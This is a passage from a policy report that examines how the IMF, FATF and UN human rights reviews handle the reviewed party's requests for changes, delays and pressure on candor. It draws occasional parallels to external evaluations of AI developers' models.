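The IMF's 2005 review found that over a third of published reports had substantive changes. About 60% of the deletions made a report somewhat less candid, and 5% significantly altered a key message. The 60% is not in itself a sign of abuse, since deleting any true and relevant sentence makes a report less candid, even if the deletion also prevents a bank run. The 5% is more worrying, because readers of those reports would have received a different message from the one the staff wrote.

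In 2009 the IMF reported long delays before publication and some toning down of reports. In 2013 it classified about 5% of deletions and 10% of corrections as doubtful under the rules.

For the 2024 review, IMF staff repeated the exercise on a fifth of the requests from 2019, 2021 and 2022. They focused on deletions and on corrections for evident ambiguity, the two kinds most likely to cause arguments. The IMF concluded that it should have rejected four of the corrections it had approved, about 1% of those checked, and two of the deletions, about 5%. These percentages imply samples of roughly 400 corrections and 40 deletions.

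Publication has become more common since the 2013 review. From 2014 to 2022 the IMF published an average of 95% of the Board documents that its policy covers, up from 89% in 2009–12. Of 1,628 reports on individual countries, 65 remained unpublished, none of them about an advanced economy. Five countries (Antigua and Barbuda, Bahrain, Brunei Darussalam, Oman and Turkmenistan) accounted for about 42% of the unpublished reports.

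The IMF's refusal to make edits doesn't seem to be the main reason governments blocked reports. In 78% of the unpublished cases, the government had asked for no changes or had received all the changes it wanted. The IMF rejected a requested deletion in only three of the 65 reports.

Reports also come out faster. The average time between the Board's consideration and publication fell from 33 days in 2009–12 to 16 days in 2014–22, though a third of reports still took more than two weeks and 12% took more than four. Arguments over wording explain few of the longest delays. Among reports from 2018–22 that took more than four weeks, about 90% had no unresolved requests for changes at the four-week mark, so the IMF was most likely waiting for the country's consent to publish. In 2024 it adopted deadlines to address this problem.

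Governments gave a different account in a survey for the review, where 54% of the authorities who answered said that discussions about changes had contributed at least slightly to delays. Both accounts could be right, since a discussion can add a few days without causing a month's delay.

The share of published country reports with corrections rose from 65% in 2009–12 to about 75% in 2014–22. The share with deletions fell from 21% to 12% (leaving out 2020 and 2021, when the IMF suspended many consultations because of the pandemic). Most of that fall came from deletions about the financial sector, which affected 12% of reports in the earlier period and 5% in the later one. The IMF thinks governments became less nervous about this subject as the 2008 financial crisis receded.

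The averages hide large differences between groups of countries:

| Country reports, 2014–22 | Advanced economies | Emerging markets | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average days from Board to publication | 7 | 19 | 18 |
| Reports with corrections | 88% | 71% | 37% |
| Correction requests per report | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| Correction requests approved | 88.5% | 86.2% | 87.8% |
| Deletion requests per report | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
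| Deletion requests approved | 65.1% | 64.6% | 61.9% |

Staff took the similar approval rates as evidence that they treat countries evenly. That is some reassurance, but advanced economies still get more corrections because they ask for so many more. At these rates, a typical report on an advanced economy has about 16 approved corrections and one on a low-income country has fewer than three. The traditional explanation for the gap within the IMF is that its staff work more closely with countries that borrow, and so make fewer mistakes about them. If the real reason is that low-income countries have less analytical capacity to find mistakes, as some Directors suggested in 2013, their reports could contain more uncorrected errors, although nobody has checked this.

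Before 2013, 35% of reports on advanced economies had deletions, compared with 24% of those on emerging markets. In 2014–22 the order reversed, with deletions in 12% and 17% of reports respectively. This weakens the case for the strongest suspicion of favouritism, that rich countries were using the rules to hide bad news.

Approval rates also leave out requests that never reached the department that decides on them. About half of the mission chiefs in the IMF's survey said they screened requests from the authorities first. Of those who did, 59% had held back at least a quarter of the requests. Screening was most common for advanced economies, where 80% of mission chiefs did it, compared with 41% for low-income countries. The true approval rate for advanced economies is therefore probably lower than the one in the table. Screening may also help explain why only 32% of Executive Directors thought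 the IMF approved most of their countries' correction requests, when the official rate was 87%.

### Softening before anyone asks

The IMF's surveys give some idea of how much staff hold back while writing. Of the 148 mission chiefs the IMF contacted, 109 answered questions about their most recent reports. Only 5% said that changes before publication had removed important economic information to any extent. But 26% had felt at least slight pressure from the authorities or Executive Directors to water down the report, and 47% said the need to maintain good relations with the authorities had made them less candid.

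Most of those who felt constrained chose "slightly", and very few chose "to a great extent". Still, the gap between 5% and 47% suggests that reports lose more candor as staff draft them than through later edits.

Because the IMF bans politically motivated deletions, a government's best chance of keeping an embarrassing sentence out of a report may be to persuade staff not to write it. The IMF tells staff that a country's plans for publication should not affect their candor, but also that they should avoid wording that "may be considered insulting or divisive" in the country. Avoiding such wording is reasonable, since a needless insult might stop officials from listening to the rest of the report. But it requires each economist to judge political sensitivity in private, and the IMF refuses to make that judgement openly because it would be too subjective.

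Of the 74 authorities who responded, 48% said that political sensitivities had watered down the message of reports on their country at least slightly. The figure was 61% for emerging markets and 30% for advanced economies. It isn't clear whether they thought this was bad, and some may have asked for it themselves.

Large member states are particularly hard for the IMF to criticise because they provide much of its money and hold many of the votes on its Board. In 2011, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office examined why the IMF had failed to warn of the financial crisis. Many staff believed there were limits to how far they could criticise the policies of the largest shareholders. The evaluators thought self-censorship had been a significant factor even where nobody applied overt political pressure. But they gave more weight to other causes, including groupthink and a general belief that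 a major crisis in a large advanced economy was unlikely, both of which could stop staff from seeing the danger in the first place.

The 2024 survey suggests that a country's size may still matter. Five of the 11 mission chiefs for countries in the G20, a group of major economies, reported pressure from the authorities or Directors to water down their reports, compared with 23% of the other 98. Seven of the 11 said the need for good relations had constrained them, compared with 45% of the others. Eleven people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the results fit what the evaluators heard in 2011.

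Some of this softening may come from publication itself rather than from prior review. An economist might tone down a warning about a bank because the government will object to it, or because depositors will read it. Only the first reason would disappear if the IMF stopped letting governments ask for changes. In the survey, 29% of mission chiefs said that the expectation of publication had constrained their candor, compared with 47% who mentioned relations with the authorities. Those relations would still put pressure on mission chiefs if prior review ended.

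The veto seems to have its own effect on reports. Among Executive Directors, 37% said the authorities' power to withhold consent had caused some watering down of reports on their countries, while only 11% said the same of the risk that authorities would cooperate less in future. Mission chiefs reported almost the reverse, perhaps because they deal with the officials, while Directors deal with the formal decision on publication.

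Publication can also make governments less frank with the IMF. In a 2013 evaluation of the IMF's role as an adviser, the Independent Evaluation Office found that some authorities were reluctant to consult the IMF on sensitive matters, partly because they feared disclosure. It recommended that the IMF do more to reduce unnecessary fears of disclosure. Even a candid report can therefore be incomplete, because officials may have withheld the most important facts. Strict rules on deletion may make this problem worse. Just over half of the Directors said that rejected requests for changes had constrained candid reporting on their countries, although Directors have an interest in looser rules.

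Borrowing countries allow a partial test of these explanations, because they need the IMF's money and can hardly refuse publication. If governments' bargaining power causes softening, mission chiefs should feel less pressure from borrowers, and 18% of mission chiefs for borrowers reported pressure to water down their message, compared with 30% of those working on other countries. If publication causes softening, reports on borrowers should be softened more, and 34% of their mission chiefs felt constrained by expected publication, compared with 27% of the rest. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, and borrowers differ from other countries in many other ways.

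### Did narrow grounds reduce improper changes?

In its 2005 review, the IMF found that 60% of deletions made reports at least somewhat less candid. In 2024, it found that 5% of deletions broke the rules, but it did not measure their effect on candor again. A deletion can follow every rule and still hide what worried the staff most, so it is unclear whether the average deletion now does less damage than in 2005.

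The checks from 2013 and 2024 are more comparable. Doubtful deletions stayed at about 5%, though the 2024 figure rested on two cases, so one more or one fewer would have changed it noticeably. Doubtful corrections fell from 10% to 1%, which is an improvement if staff used the same standard both times, but they may not have. The 2013 "grey zone" could include changes that were merely debatable, whereas in 2024 staff counted only those they thought the IMF should have rejected. The Strategy, Policy, and Review Department, which approves the changes, also prepared the 2024 analysis, and an outside reviewer might have judged them more strictly.

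Even if corrections did become more proper, the written grounds may not be the reason. "Evident ambiguity" was already a permitted ground in 2013, so it can't explain why staff later applied that ground better. Supervision did change after 2013. The IMF began handling common requests more uniformly and giving the Board an annual list of every request, with the reasons for any rejection. This gives staff a strong incentive to have good reasons, because they know that 24 or so Directors may read them.

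The decline in deletions probably has a different cause. Most of it was in the financial sector, and it returned the rate to roughly its level before the 2008 crisis, so governments probably had fewer frightening facts about their banks to hide. Staff may also have learned to leave out details that a government would want removed. The published rate excludes debt results that the IMF itself has ordered removed since 2022.

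The best evidence for narrow grounds is that staff use them to refuse requests. Staff rejected 36% of deletion requests and 13% of correction requests in 2014–22, and these refusals seldom led to an appeal or an unpublished report. Refusing deletions also appears to have done little harm. Of the mission chiefs who answered a question about this, 96% said that publishing the disputed material caused no adverse reaction from markets or the public. Most mission chiefs also believed that looser rules would lead to more unreasonable requests and less candid reports.

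A short written list probably helps staff resist pressure for changes, because an economist can tell a finance minister that the rules forbid a change without defending each word. But the IMF also has a separate department that approves changes and a Board that has already seen the original, so we can't tell from the IMF's figures how well the list would work alone. There is much less reason to think the list keeps staff candid while they are still writing.

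The IMF's 2026 guidance asks departments to log the requests for changes they turn down themselves, once the software allows it, and to keep a copy of each. These records would show for the first time how many changes governments request, and how often mission chiefs refuse them before anyone else at the IMF has to decide.

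## Who decides when a country disputes a FATF evaluation?

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sends a government two full drafts of its evaluation, including the proposed ratings, and meets its officials to settle disagreements, but the government can't stop publication. If the government still disputes a rating at the end, the assessors' view stands unless FATF's other members agree to change it. The IMF's arrangement is almost the reverse. IMF staff don't show a government their written criticism until the Executive Board has the report, but the government can then refuse to let the IMF publish it.

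### What FATF rates, and what a poor rating costs

A mutual evaluation examines how well a country prevents money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. It is "mutual" because officials from other countries do the assessing, and their own countries are assessed later. According to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, FATF treats a country as compliant only if it can demonstrate this to the other members.

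FATF gives each country two sets of ratings. The 40 technical compliance ratings, one for each of FATF's Recommendations, show whether the country has the right laws and institutions. Each can be compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. The 11 effectiveness ratings show whether the system gets results, and each can be high, substantial, moderate or low. A country might have an excellent law that makes companies reveal their true owners and still get a low effectiveness rating because nobody enforces it.

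A country's effectiveness is easier to dispute than the content of its laws. Anyone can look up whether a law requires banks to keep records for five years, but assessors have to judge whether 40 convictions a year is a good result given the country's size and level of crime. AI evaluations have a similar split between checking whether a developer has a safeguard and judging whether it works well enough.

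FATF (2022) set out which ratings lead to closer supervision. Any one of the results in a column is enough:

| | Enhanced follow-up | Referral for possible grey-listing |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance | One non-compliant rating, five partially compliant ratings, or one partially compliant rating on any of six core Recommendations | 15 ratings of partially compliant or worse, or three on the six core Recommendations |
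| Effectiveness | One low rating, or six moderate ratings | Six low ratings, or nine ratings of moderate or low, of which at least two are low |

Countries with better results go into regular follow-up and report on their own progress after three years. The others go into enhanced follow-up, where experts from other countries check their progress. If a country has left too much undone, FATF can send a high-level mission, criticise the country publicly and eventually consider suspending its membership.

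Referral is more serious. A referred country has about a year to improve before FATF may place it under "increased monitoring", known as the grey list. FATF doesn't list every referred country, because it aims its lists at those that pose the greatest risk to the international financial system (FATF, 2022). A grey-listed country must carry out an action plan by agreed deadlines. NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026) dates Monaco's listing to June 2024, and FATF removed it on October 30, 2026.

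Being listed harms a country mainly through how banks respond. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) relays a notice from the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, which told American financial institutions to consider FATF's position on listed countries when they review their risk policies. A bank that does so may ask customers in those countries more questions, or decide not to serve them. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar are on a separate blacklist, and FATF asks other countries to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea.

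Governments therefore have good reason to dispute a single rating. Suppose a country has two low ratings for effectiveness, eight moderate and one substantial, and its laws alone would not lead to referral. FATF would refer it because of the two low ratings. If the government persuaded the assessors to raise one to moderate, FATF would only place the country in enhanced follow-up.

### From the visit to publication

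The timetable below comes from the procedures that FATF updated in October 2024 for its fifth round of evaluations. FATF amended them again in June 2026, so some details may have changed. FATF expects the IMF, the World Bank and its own regional partner bodies to use the same or similar procedures (*Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up*, 2023), so they matter well beyond FATF's members.

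The report's technical annex goes through the country's laws one Recommendation at a time. Weeks count from the end of the assessors' visit.

| Time | What happens | Time for the country to comment |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months before the visit | The country sends information on its laws and risks | |
| 5 months before | Assessors send the first draft of the technical annex, with or without ratings | 3 weeks |
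| 3 months before | Assessors send the second draft of the annex, with preliminary ratings, to the country and the independent reviewers | 3 weeks |
| Visit | Assessors spend 13 to 16 working days in the country and leave a written summary of their preliminary findings | |
| Week 5 | Assessors send the first draft of the whole report, with ratings | 4 weeks |
| Week 13 | Assessors send the second draft to the country and the reviewers | 3 weeks |
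| Week 20 | Assessors and the country meet face to face for a day and a half | |
| Week 23 | All FATF members receive the draft and have two weeks to comment | The country's comments go to members with the draft |
| Week 29 | The Plenary, the meeting of all FATF members, discusses and adopts the report | The country makes a short opening statement |
| Weeks 30 to 32 | FATF staff make the agreed changes, and the country checks for errors | 2 weeks |
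| Weeks 33 and 34 | Members may raise serious concerns about quality and consistency | |
| Week 35 | FATF publishes the report, if nobody has raised such concerns | |

The country has a total of 13 weeks to comment in writing on drafts before the Plenary. The AI companies in METR's 2026 pilot received the public report one week before its planned publication date.

Even without any comments from the country, the 35-week process would probably take about six months. FATF might save eight weeks by skipping the country's comments on the first full draft and the revision that follows. It would save little by skipping the comments on the second draft, because the reviewers are reading that draft at the same time.

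FATF began a strategic review in 2019, partly to make its next round of evaluations more timely. The new round runs on a shorter cycle of six years, so FATF plans to visit countries more often. But the minimum time between the visit and the Plenary rose from 27 weeks in the April 2022 version of the procedures to 29 weeks in the 2024 version, so FATF doesn't expect to finish each report sooner.

Some reports take longer than the usual timetable. According to FATF (2026), assessors visited Canada in November 2025 and the Plenary adopted the report in June 2026. FATF planned to publish it in September or October, along with a report on Türkiye (FATF, 2026). That is ten or eleven months after the Canadian visit, and at least ten weeks after adoption instead of the usual six. A dispute over the final text probably doesn't explain the later date, because FATF announced the plan on the day the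 Plenary ended, before members had their chance to raise concerns. The summer break or translation may be a better explanation. FATF also consults each country on the release date.

The United States had a shorter wait of at most nine months. Its visit took place in March 2026 (FATF, 2026), and the results were public by December 1.

### Who holds the pen

FATF's President appoints the assessors, usually five or six experts in law, finance and law enforcement. The assessed country has no say in the choice. The assessors alone decide the draft's text and proposed ratings.

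The assessors can reject all of the country's comments. But FATF wants them to explain, with each draft, how they used the information the country sent, what they left out and why, and where they won't change their minds. This gives the country a reasoned answer without giving it control, and makes the assessors less likely to ignore an awkward document.

Three independent reviewers read the second draft. Two come from FATF's side and one from another body that carries out such assessments, and none comes from the same country as an assessor. They can see the evidence the country submitted and its comments on the first draft. They check that the analysis supports the ratings and that the report is consistent with earlier reports on other countries. A reviewer might point out, for example, that FATF gave another country a lower rating on similar evidence.

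The assessors must respond to all of the reviewers' substantive comments, but can still keep the original text. The reviewers therefore have less power than the IMF department that has to approve every correction and deletion.

Any remaining dispute goes to the Plenary. A working group of members first lists the key issues, usually five and at most seven, which the country can help choose. The working group settles what it can, and the Plenary discusses the rest. The Plenary normally spends three or four hours on the entire report, so a country that disputes fifteen ratings can't expect a full debate on each.

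The Plenary can overrule the assessors only by consensus of its members, not counting the assessed country. Suppose the assessors rate a country low on prosecuting money launderers, and its government argues for a moderate rating. If the government persuades only half the members, the rating stays low. If FATF instead required a consensus to approve each rating, a single ally could block the low one.

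FATF does not publish how many objections would break a consensus. In the groups that monitor referred countries, the chairs judge whether there is consensus, so a single member holding out may not always be enough to break it. But a country disputing its evaluation clearly needs much broader support than it would under a majority vote.

The same rule protects ratings that are too generous. If the assessors had given in and proposed a moderate rating, members who thought it should be low would need a consensus to lower it, and the country's allies could block the change. A government therefore gains far more by persuading five or six assessors before the Plenary than by trying to persuade dozens of other governments during it.

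The Plenary can also decline to adopt a report that needs major changes and return to it at its next meeting. FATF holds three Plenaries a year, so this would add about four months. After adoption, FATF reopens a report only if at least two parties other than the assessed country raise the same concern within two weeks. The concern has to be grave enough to threaten the credibility of FATF as a whole, such as a rating that plainly contradicts the analysis. The assessed country could presumably ask other governments to raise a concern.

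A government can't stop an evaluation by stalling either. Under the 2022 procedures, if a country misses its deadlines, FATF's President may write to the responsible minister and FATF may publicise the delay. If postponing the report isn't feasible, the assessors finish it with whatever information they have. The government also can't block publication by withholding consent, because FATF publishes every mutual evaluation of its members. FATF promises to keep confidential information out of the published text, but it has no detailed grounds for deletion like the IMF's.

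### Why outsiders can't count the changes

Outsiders can't compare the ratings in FATF's first drafts with those in its published reports, so there is no public count of how many ratings rose or fell after the assessed country commented or after the Plenary debate. FATF treats the drafts, the country's comments and the internal discussions as confidential, and the people involved must sign confidentiality agreements. FATF and the country must both consent before a draft is released.

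FATF could count the rating changes between draft and final reports and check a sample of them, as the IMF did with its deletions. It has each draft, the comments on it and the assessors' replies. Even a total for the whole round of evaluations would show whether ratings usually go up, without identifying any one country.

FATF does publish some rating upgrades, but they are weak evidence of how well a country argued over the original draft. During follow-up, a country can ask for a better technical rating on a Recommendation where it did badly. FATF considers the request only if the country's laws, institutions or operations have changed, or if FATF's own standards have. An upgrade therefore tends to show that the country has passed a better law.

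Researchers could instead check the published ratings for bias by testing whether powerful countries score better than their laws and results deserve. They would need an independent measure of what each country deserves, which is hard to find for effectiveness. Even if they found a bias, it could have arisen because the assessors were timid from the start, gave way at the face-to-face meeting, or lost the argument in the Plenary.

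The IMF and the World Bank lead some assessments of FATF members, and FATF's Plenary has to approve these too. FATF expects only five or six of them in a round, so a difference between their ratings and those from other assessments could easily come from the choice of countries.

One recent result suggests that influence doesn't always protect a country from a bad rating. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that FATF gave the United States, one of its most influential members, the worst available rating, "low", on the transparency of company ownership and placed it in enhanced follow-up. This is only one rating, though, and without the drafts outsiders can't tell whether the assessors originally proposed other ratings this low.

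Governments also influence the rules that determine the consequences of a rating. While revising its procedures, FATF rejected a proposal to lower the threshold for closer scrutiny, which may have kept some major economies off the grey list. A large country might accept a harsh rating more readily if it has already helped ensure that the rating won't lead to a listing.

FATF's assessors may also soften findings in advance, as some IMF mission chiefs do to keep good relations with governments. They might feel less pressure to do so, since they go back to their ordinary jobs after one evaluation rather than returning to the same ministry every year. But they work for governments that will face evaluations of their own, perhaps by assessors from the country they have just criticised. An anonymous survey of former assessors would help show which effect is stronger.

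### Better evidence or a better bargain?

The case for letting countries comment is stronger for FATF evaluations than at the IMF. Five or six assessors with about three weeks in a country will miss things, especially when they rely on translated laws and statistics that several agencies collect in different ways. Because the burden of proof is on the country, gaps in the evidence count against it. Suppose the assessors give a low rating because they found no cases of the police confiscating criminals' money, and the government then sends records of 60 such cases from before the visit. Raising the rating would make the report more accurate, even though it would look like a concession to someone counting the changes.

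FATF limits the evidence a country can use to dispute its evaluation. Assessors consider only laws in force and results complete by the end of their visit. If a government passes a new law after reading the draft report, it has to wait for follow-up to seek a better rating. This rule keeps the comment period focused on what was true at the time of the visit, although the published report may be out of date about a law that has since changed.

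Assessors also have sources that the government doesn't control. They meet banks and other private organisations, and can ask to meet them without officials present if they think the officials would make people less frank. If a ministry objects that banks do report suspicious payments, the assessors may already have heard otherwise from the banks.

FATF also says in its procedures that it hopes the two sides will gradually narrow their disagreements. A government that has had a fair hearing may be more willing to carry out the recommendations, but the threat of the grey list gives it a strong reason to do so anyway, and the two effects would be difficult to separate.

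Bargaining is a worry because ratings are easy to compromise on. If the assessors think a country deserves a low rating and the country thinks it deserves a substantial one, they could settle on "moderate". Disputes over facts, such as whether a law is in force, seldom have a midpoint. FATF tells both sides to try to resolve their disagreements at the face-to-face meeting, and the assessors know that any that remain may take up the Plenary's time. The assessors might give way on two ratings to protect the three they care about most, and each concession could look reasonable by itself.

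FATF seems to have recognised some of this risk. Its 2024 procedures, unlike the 2022 version, allow an extra review if the assessors change the report so much after the face-to-face meeting that its quality or consistency could suffer. Where possible, the procedures also exclude FATF staff who worked on a report from choosing which issues the members will debate.

These safeguards do less about concessions assessors make before the draft goes to members. Assessors must then say what they changed in response to the reviewers, but FATF doesn't require them to do the same for changes they made at the country's request. If they raised a rating between the first and second drafts, the country would have no reason to bring it up again. The three reviewers could notice, because they have the country's comments on the first draft, but most members might never hear about it. The IMF's Board, by contrast,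 sees nearly every change.

FATF is therefore well protected against a government that tries to block a report or overturn a rating in public, but less protected against one that quietly persuades the assessors. The Plenary resembles a panel that could settle disputes over AI reports, but it can only deal with disputes that reach it. FATF could reduce much of this weakness by giving members a list of every rating that changed after the first draft, with the assessors' reason for each change. It would not need to publish the drafts, and assessors could easily defend honest corrections.

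## What do UN human rights reviews show about replies, pressure and delay?

The UN relies more on the right of reply than the IMF or FATF does. In its main review of human rights, a government can publicly reject any criticism but can't remove it from the report. UN officials also investigate some countries themselves, and they normally show the government a draft before publishing. Rwanda and China both fought hard over what those officials had written about them. The UN gave Rwanda a firm deadline for comments but didn't give China one until very late.

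### How states review each other

In the Universal Periodic Review, other governments review each UN member state's human rights record every four to five years. The UN Human Rights Council's *Institution-building of the United Nations Human Rights Council* (2007) sets the rules. The Council's 47 member states form the working group for each review, and any other UN member can take part.

Reviewers work from three documents. The state under review describes its own record in up to 20 pages, the same limit as the other two documents combined. The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), the system's secretariat, compiles up to 10 pages of findings from UN bodies, including the state's comments on them. OHCHR also summarises submissions from campaign groups and others in up to 10 pages.

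The state then presents its report at a meeting in Geneva. The meeting usually lasts three and a half hours, with 70 minutes for the state and 140 shared among the other governments (Terman and Voeten 2017, *The relational politics of shame*). Those governments make recommendations, and three states drawn by lot write up the proceedings with OHCHR's help. The reviewed state may ask for one of the three to come from its own region, and may ask once for a replacement.

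The state must say which recommendations it supports. The Council lists the others as "noted", next to any comments from the state, and prints both kinds in the final report. If five governments recommend that a state release its jailed journalists, the state can answer that the journalists are criminals and decline all five recommendations, but all five will still appear in the report. The state's allies can't remove them either, because each recommendation belongs to the government that made it and needs nobody else's agreement. A change to a FATF rating, by contrast, needs a consensus.

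The state can still crowd out criticism by asking friendly governments to use up the speaking time. At Tunisia's 2008 review, 64 states spoke and more than 50 congratulated it on its record. Japan called it a model of democracy, and France, its former colonial ruler, avoided the subjects of torture and free expression. Less than three years later, a revolution overthrew the Tunisian government.

States usually do little about recommendations they only note. Terman and Voeten cite a count by UPR Info, a nonprofit that tracks the reviews. About halfway to their next review, states had at least partly carried out 48% of the recommendations they had accepted and 19% of the rest. This doesn't prove that accepting a recommendation makes a government act on it, since governments presumably accept many things they were already planning to do.

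Every UN member took part in the first round of reviews, but Lane (2026) describes several later cases in which states refused to cooperate or withdrew, and argues that claims about the system's success need qualifying. The Council fixes the order of reviews in advance, so the public can at least see when a state is missing.

### How candid are states about their allies?

On average, governments are slightly easier on their friends. Terman and Voeten analysed 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions of the review. UPR Info's researchers had labelled each one by hand according to its subject and the action it called for, and Terman and Voeten converted the action labels into a severity score from 1 to 3. A score of 1 means praise or a request for minimal change, such as sharing good practices, and a score of 3 means a demand that the state change its behaviour. States accepted 96%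 of the recommendations scored 1, 84% of those scored 2 and 56% of those scored 3.

Terman and Voeten measured friendship mainly by how similarly two states vote in the UN General Assembly, but they also looked at military alliances, arms sales and aid. Friendly states are more likely to speak at each other's reviews, so the researchers first modelled which governments would take part and then how severe they would be. They adjusted for how each government usually reviews others, how each reviewed state is usually treated, and the gap between the two states' records on abuses such as torture. The result is therefore unlikely to arise just because some governments are always polite, or because states with good records tend to be friends.

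When two states' voting was closer by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between pairs), the reviewer's average severity was 0.13 points lower. When the two had a formal military alliance, it was another 0.04 points lower. Donors were also gentler with states that received a large share of their aid. But military allies still made 1,454 of the most severe recommendations to each other.

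States took criticism from friends more seriously. The same increase in voting similarity raised the chance that a state would accept a recommendation by 6 percentage points, and by 8 points for the most severe ones. A recommendation from a state's arms supplier was about 5 points more likely to be accepted. Terman and Voeten think this is because a government can dismiss a rival's criticism as hostility, but a friend's criticism seems sincere because it puts a valuable relationship at risk.

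A less flattering explanation is that a friendly government may know what the other state is willing to accept and ask for only that. Terman and Voeten compared recommendations on similar subjects and of equal severity, but they used eight broad subjects and three levels of severity, so two recommendations in the same group could still be very different. For example, "abolish the death penalty" and "stop executing minors" both demand a change in behaviour, but the second is much easier to accept.

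Terman and Joshua Byun (2021), in *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime*, used data from the same reviews and found that states tend to criticise adversaries on sensitive issues, which threaten a government's power and legitimacy, and to raise safer issues with friends. The acceptance rates in the earlier study give some idea of which issues are safe. Other things being equal, states were 10 points more likely to accept recommendations about women, children and trafficking than those in the comparison group, and 6 points less likely to accept those about migration.

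A reviewer can therefore go easy on a state by criticizing it bluntly on less important issues. An AI evaluator could do the same by choosing tests it expects the developer to do well on, and readers wouldn't notice from the report's tone. In the UN review, rival states make up for some of this by raising issues that friendly ones leave out, but a developer that picks its own evaluators has no reason to invite a hostile one.

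These studies measure how politics affects peer reviewers, not the effect of showing someone a draft. France softened its remarks on Tunisia because it had a relationship to protect, not because Tunisian officials had edited them. It would have had the same reason if Tunisia had first heard the recommendations at the meeting. The closest equivalent in AI would be developers evaluating each other's models while also buying each other's services. The UN data can't isolate the effect of prior review, but they add to the evidence from the IMF's surveys that people soften criticism of those they need, whatever the rules on editing.

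### When independent experts write the conclusions

The UN also has committees of independent experts, known as treaty bodies, which check whether states are keeping the human rights treaties they have joined. A state submits a report, and the experts question its officials and then write their own conclusions. Governments nominate and elect the experts, so the process is still partly political, but unlike the delegates in the Universal Periodic Review, the experts don't speak for their governments.

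In August 2018, the committee on racial discrimination reviewed China and expressed alarm at reports that the country was detaining large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The Chinese government responded that "vocational training centres" existed for people who had committed minor offences (OHCHR, 2022), but the committee still recorded its concern.

A government can tell a committee that it has made a mistake, and the committee may correct it. The treaties let the government reply to the committee's conclusions but not rewrite them. Under the convention on racial discrimination, the committee must include any comments from the state when it reports its recommendations to the UN General Assembly. The committee on torture can decide whether to print a state's observations alongside its own in its annual report. OHCHR also includes the state's comments in its 10-page compilation for the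 Universal Periodic Review.

The committees thus let the state dispute anything, but the experts decide what their conclusions say. OpenAI's contract clause combines the right to dispute with control over the conclusions.

### Congo: a draft that leaked

Readers can seldom compare a UN draft with the published version, but a leaked draft makes this possible for OHCHR's 2010 report on the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

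The report was a "mapping exercise", an attempt to record the most serious violations in the country between March 1993 and June 2003. OHCHR's team interviewed more than 1,280 witnesses and gathered at least 1,500 documents over two years, according to UN News' *UN report on rights violations in DR Congo to be released* (2010). The final text, OHCHR's *Democratic Republic of the Congo 1993-2003* (2010), is 550 pages long and describes 617 alleged incidents.

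The dispute was over a small part of the report. After the 1994 genocide of Rwanda's Tutsis, many Rwandan Hutus, including some of the killers, fled to the Congo, then called Zaire. Rwanda's new army and its Congolese rebel allies attacked the refugees' camps in 1996 and 1997. In the draft, OHCHR's team suggested that these attacks might themselves have been genocide. The suggestion was explosive because the Rwandan government's own forces had ended the 1994 genocide.

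OHCHR sent drafts to governments in 2010, and one reached the French newspaper *Le Monde* in late August. The Associated Press (2010) reported that Rwanda had threatened to withdraw its troops from UN peacekeeping missions if the report came out unchanged. In early September the High Commissioner, Navi Pillay, gave the states concerned another month to comment. She also offered to publish their comments alongside the report on October 1, and it came out that day.

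William Schabas (2010), in *Congo Report Significantly Tones Down Language on Genocide Accusations*, set the two versions side by side. Schabas is a scholar of international criminal law, and his comparison shows changes of several kinds:

| Passage | Leaked draft | Published report |
|---|---|---|
| Character of the attacks | They were "systematic, methodological and premeditated" | The same words, but now qualified by "if proven" and "what appears to be" |
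| What the evidence could amount to | "Damning elements" that a court could classify as genocide, if proven | "Inculpatory elements" that a court could characterise as genocide, if proven |
| Intent of some commanders | It "seems possible to infer" that they meant to destroy the Hutus in the Congo in part | No such statement in the corresponding passage |
| Reasons to doubt genocide | A short passage, mainly on the refugees who were allowed to go home | Four paragraphs, covering the legal test for intent and other possible motives |
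| Closing point | Letting some refugees leave doesn't rule out genocide | A full judicial investigation is needed to settle the question |

Pillay's office kept the possibility of genocide in the report but argued for it much less strongly. The third change in the table matters most, because the draft contained a tentative conclusion about intent and the published report left the question open.

There was a good legal reason for this. International courts infer an intent to commit genocide from someone's conduct only if the conduct has no other reasonable explanation. The published report includes another explanation, that the soldiers were taking collective revenge on people they suspected of supporting the killers of 1994. Schabas thought the final version "much more balanced and appropriate", and would have preferred OHCHR not to raise genocide at all. On this view, the comment period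 made the report more accurate.

But the changes also gave Rwanda part of what it wanted, soon after it had threatened the UN's peacekeeping. *Responses To The Report*, by the advocacy group Friends of the Congo, cites *Le Monde* for the claim that the report's authors leaked the draft because they feared someone would water down the language on genocide. Schabas's account is slightly different. He understood that OHCHR was already debating whether to use the word, and thought the leaker probably wanted to make the passages impossible to remove. If he is right about the debate, some of the softening might have happened even if Rwanda hadn't protested. Comparing the draft with the final version shows what changed, but not who caused the changes.

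The leak probably protected the report, because once the draft was public, Pillay could not have dropped the subject of genocide without everyone noticing. The IMF's Board gives similar protection without a leak, because it already has the original report.

Both Rwanda and the Congo wrote replies. Rwanda's first complaint was that OHCHR failed to explain the historical context of the genocide and its aftermath. Readers can check this against the report and decide whether the context changes anything.

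### Xinjiang: a year of waiting

OHCHR's report on Xinjiang, a region in western China, took much longer to come out. OHCHR received a growing number of allegations from late 2017 that Uyghurs and other Muslims there were going missing, and it began seeking access to the region in 2018. In March 2021 it sent China a formal request for information and got no formal response. It had to rely largely on official Chinese documents, satellite images and 40 in-depth interviews, most of them remote.

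Michelle Bachelet, who was High Commissioner by then, told the Human Rights Council in September 2021 that the report was nearly finished. In December her office promised it "within weeks", but it still hadn't appeared the following June, when Human Rights Watch (2022) reminded her of this. In the meantime, she had negotiated a visit to China, which took place in May 2022.

After the visit, she said that her office was updating the assessment and would share it with the Chinese government for factual comments, according to ISHR, a human rights group in Geneva. She also promised to publish it before her term ended on August 31. In July, Reuters saw a letter in which China asked her not to publish the report (The Japan Times, 2022). On August 25, she confirmed receiving the letter and said that about 40 other states had signed it (Malay Mail, 2022). She said she had also received "substantial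 input" from China, which her office would have to review carefully, and that she could no longer guarantee publication in time.

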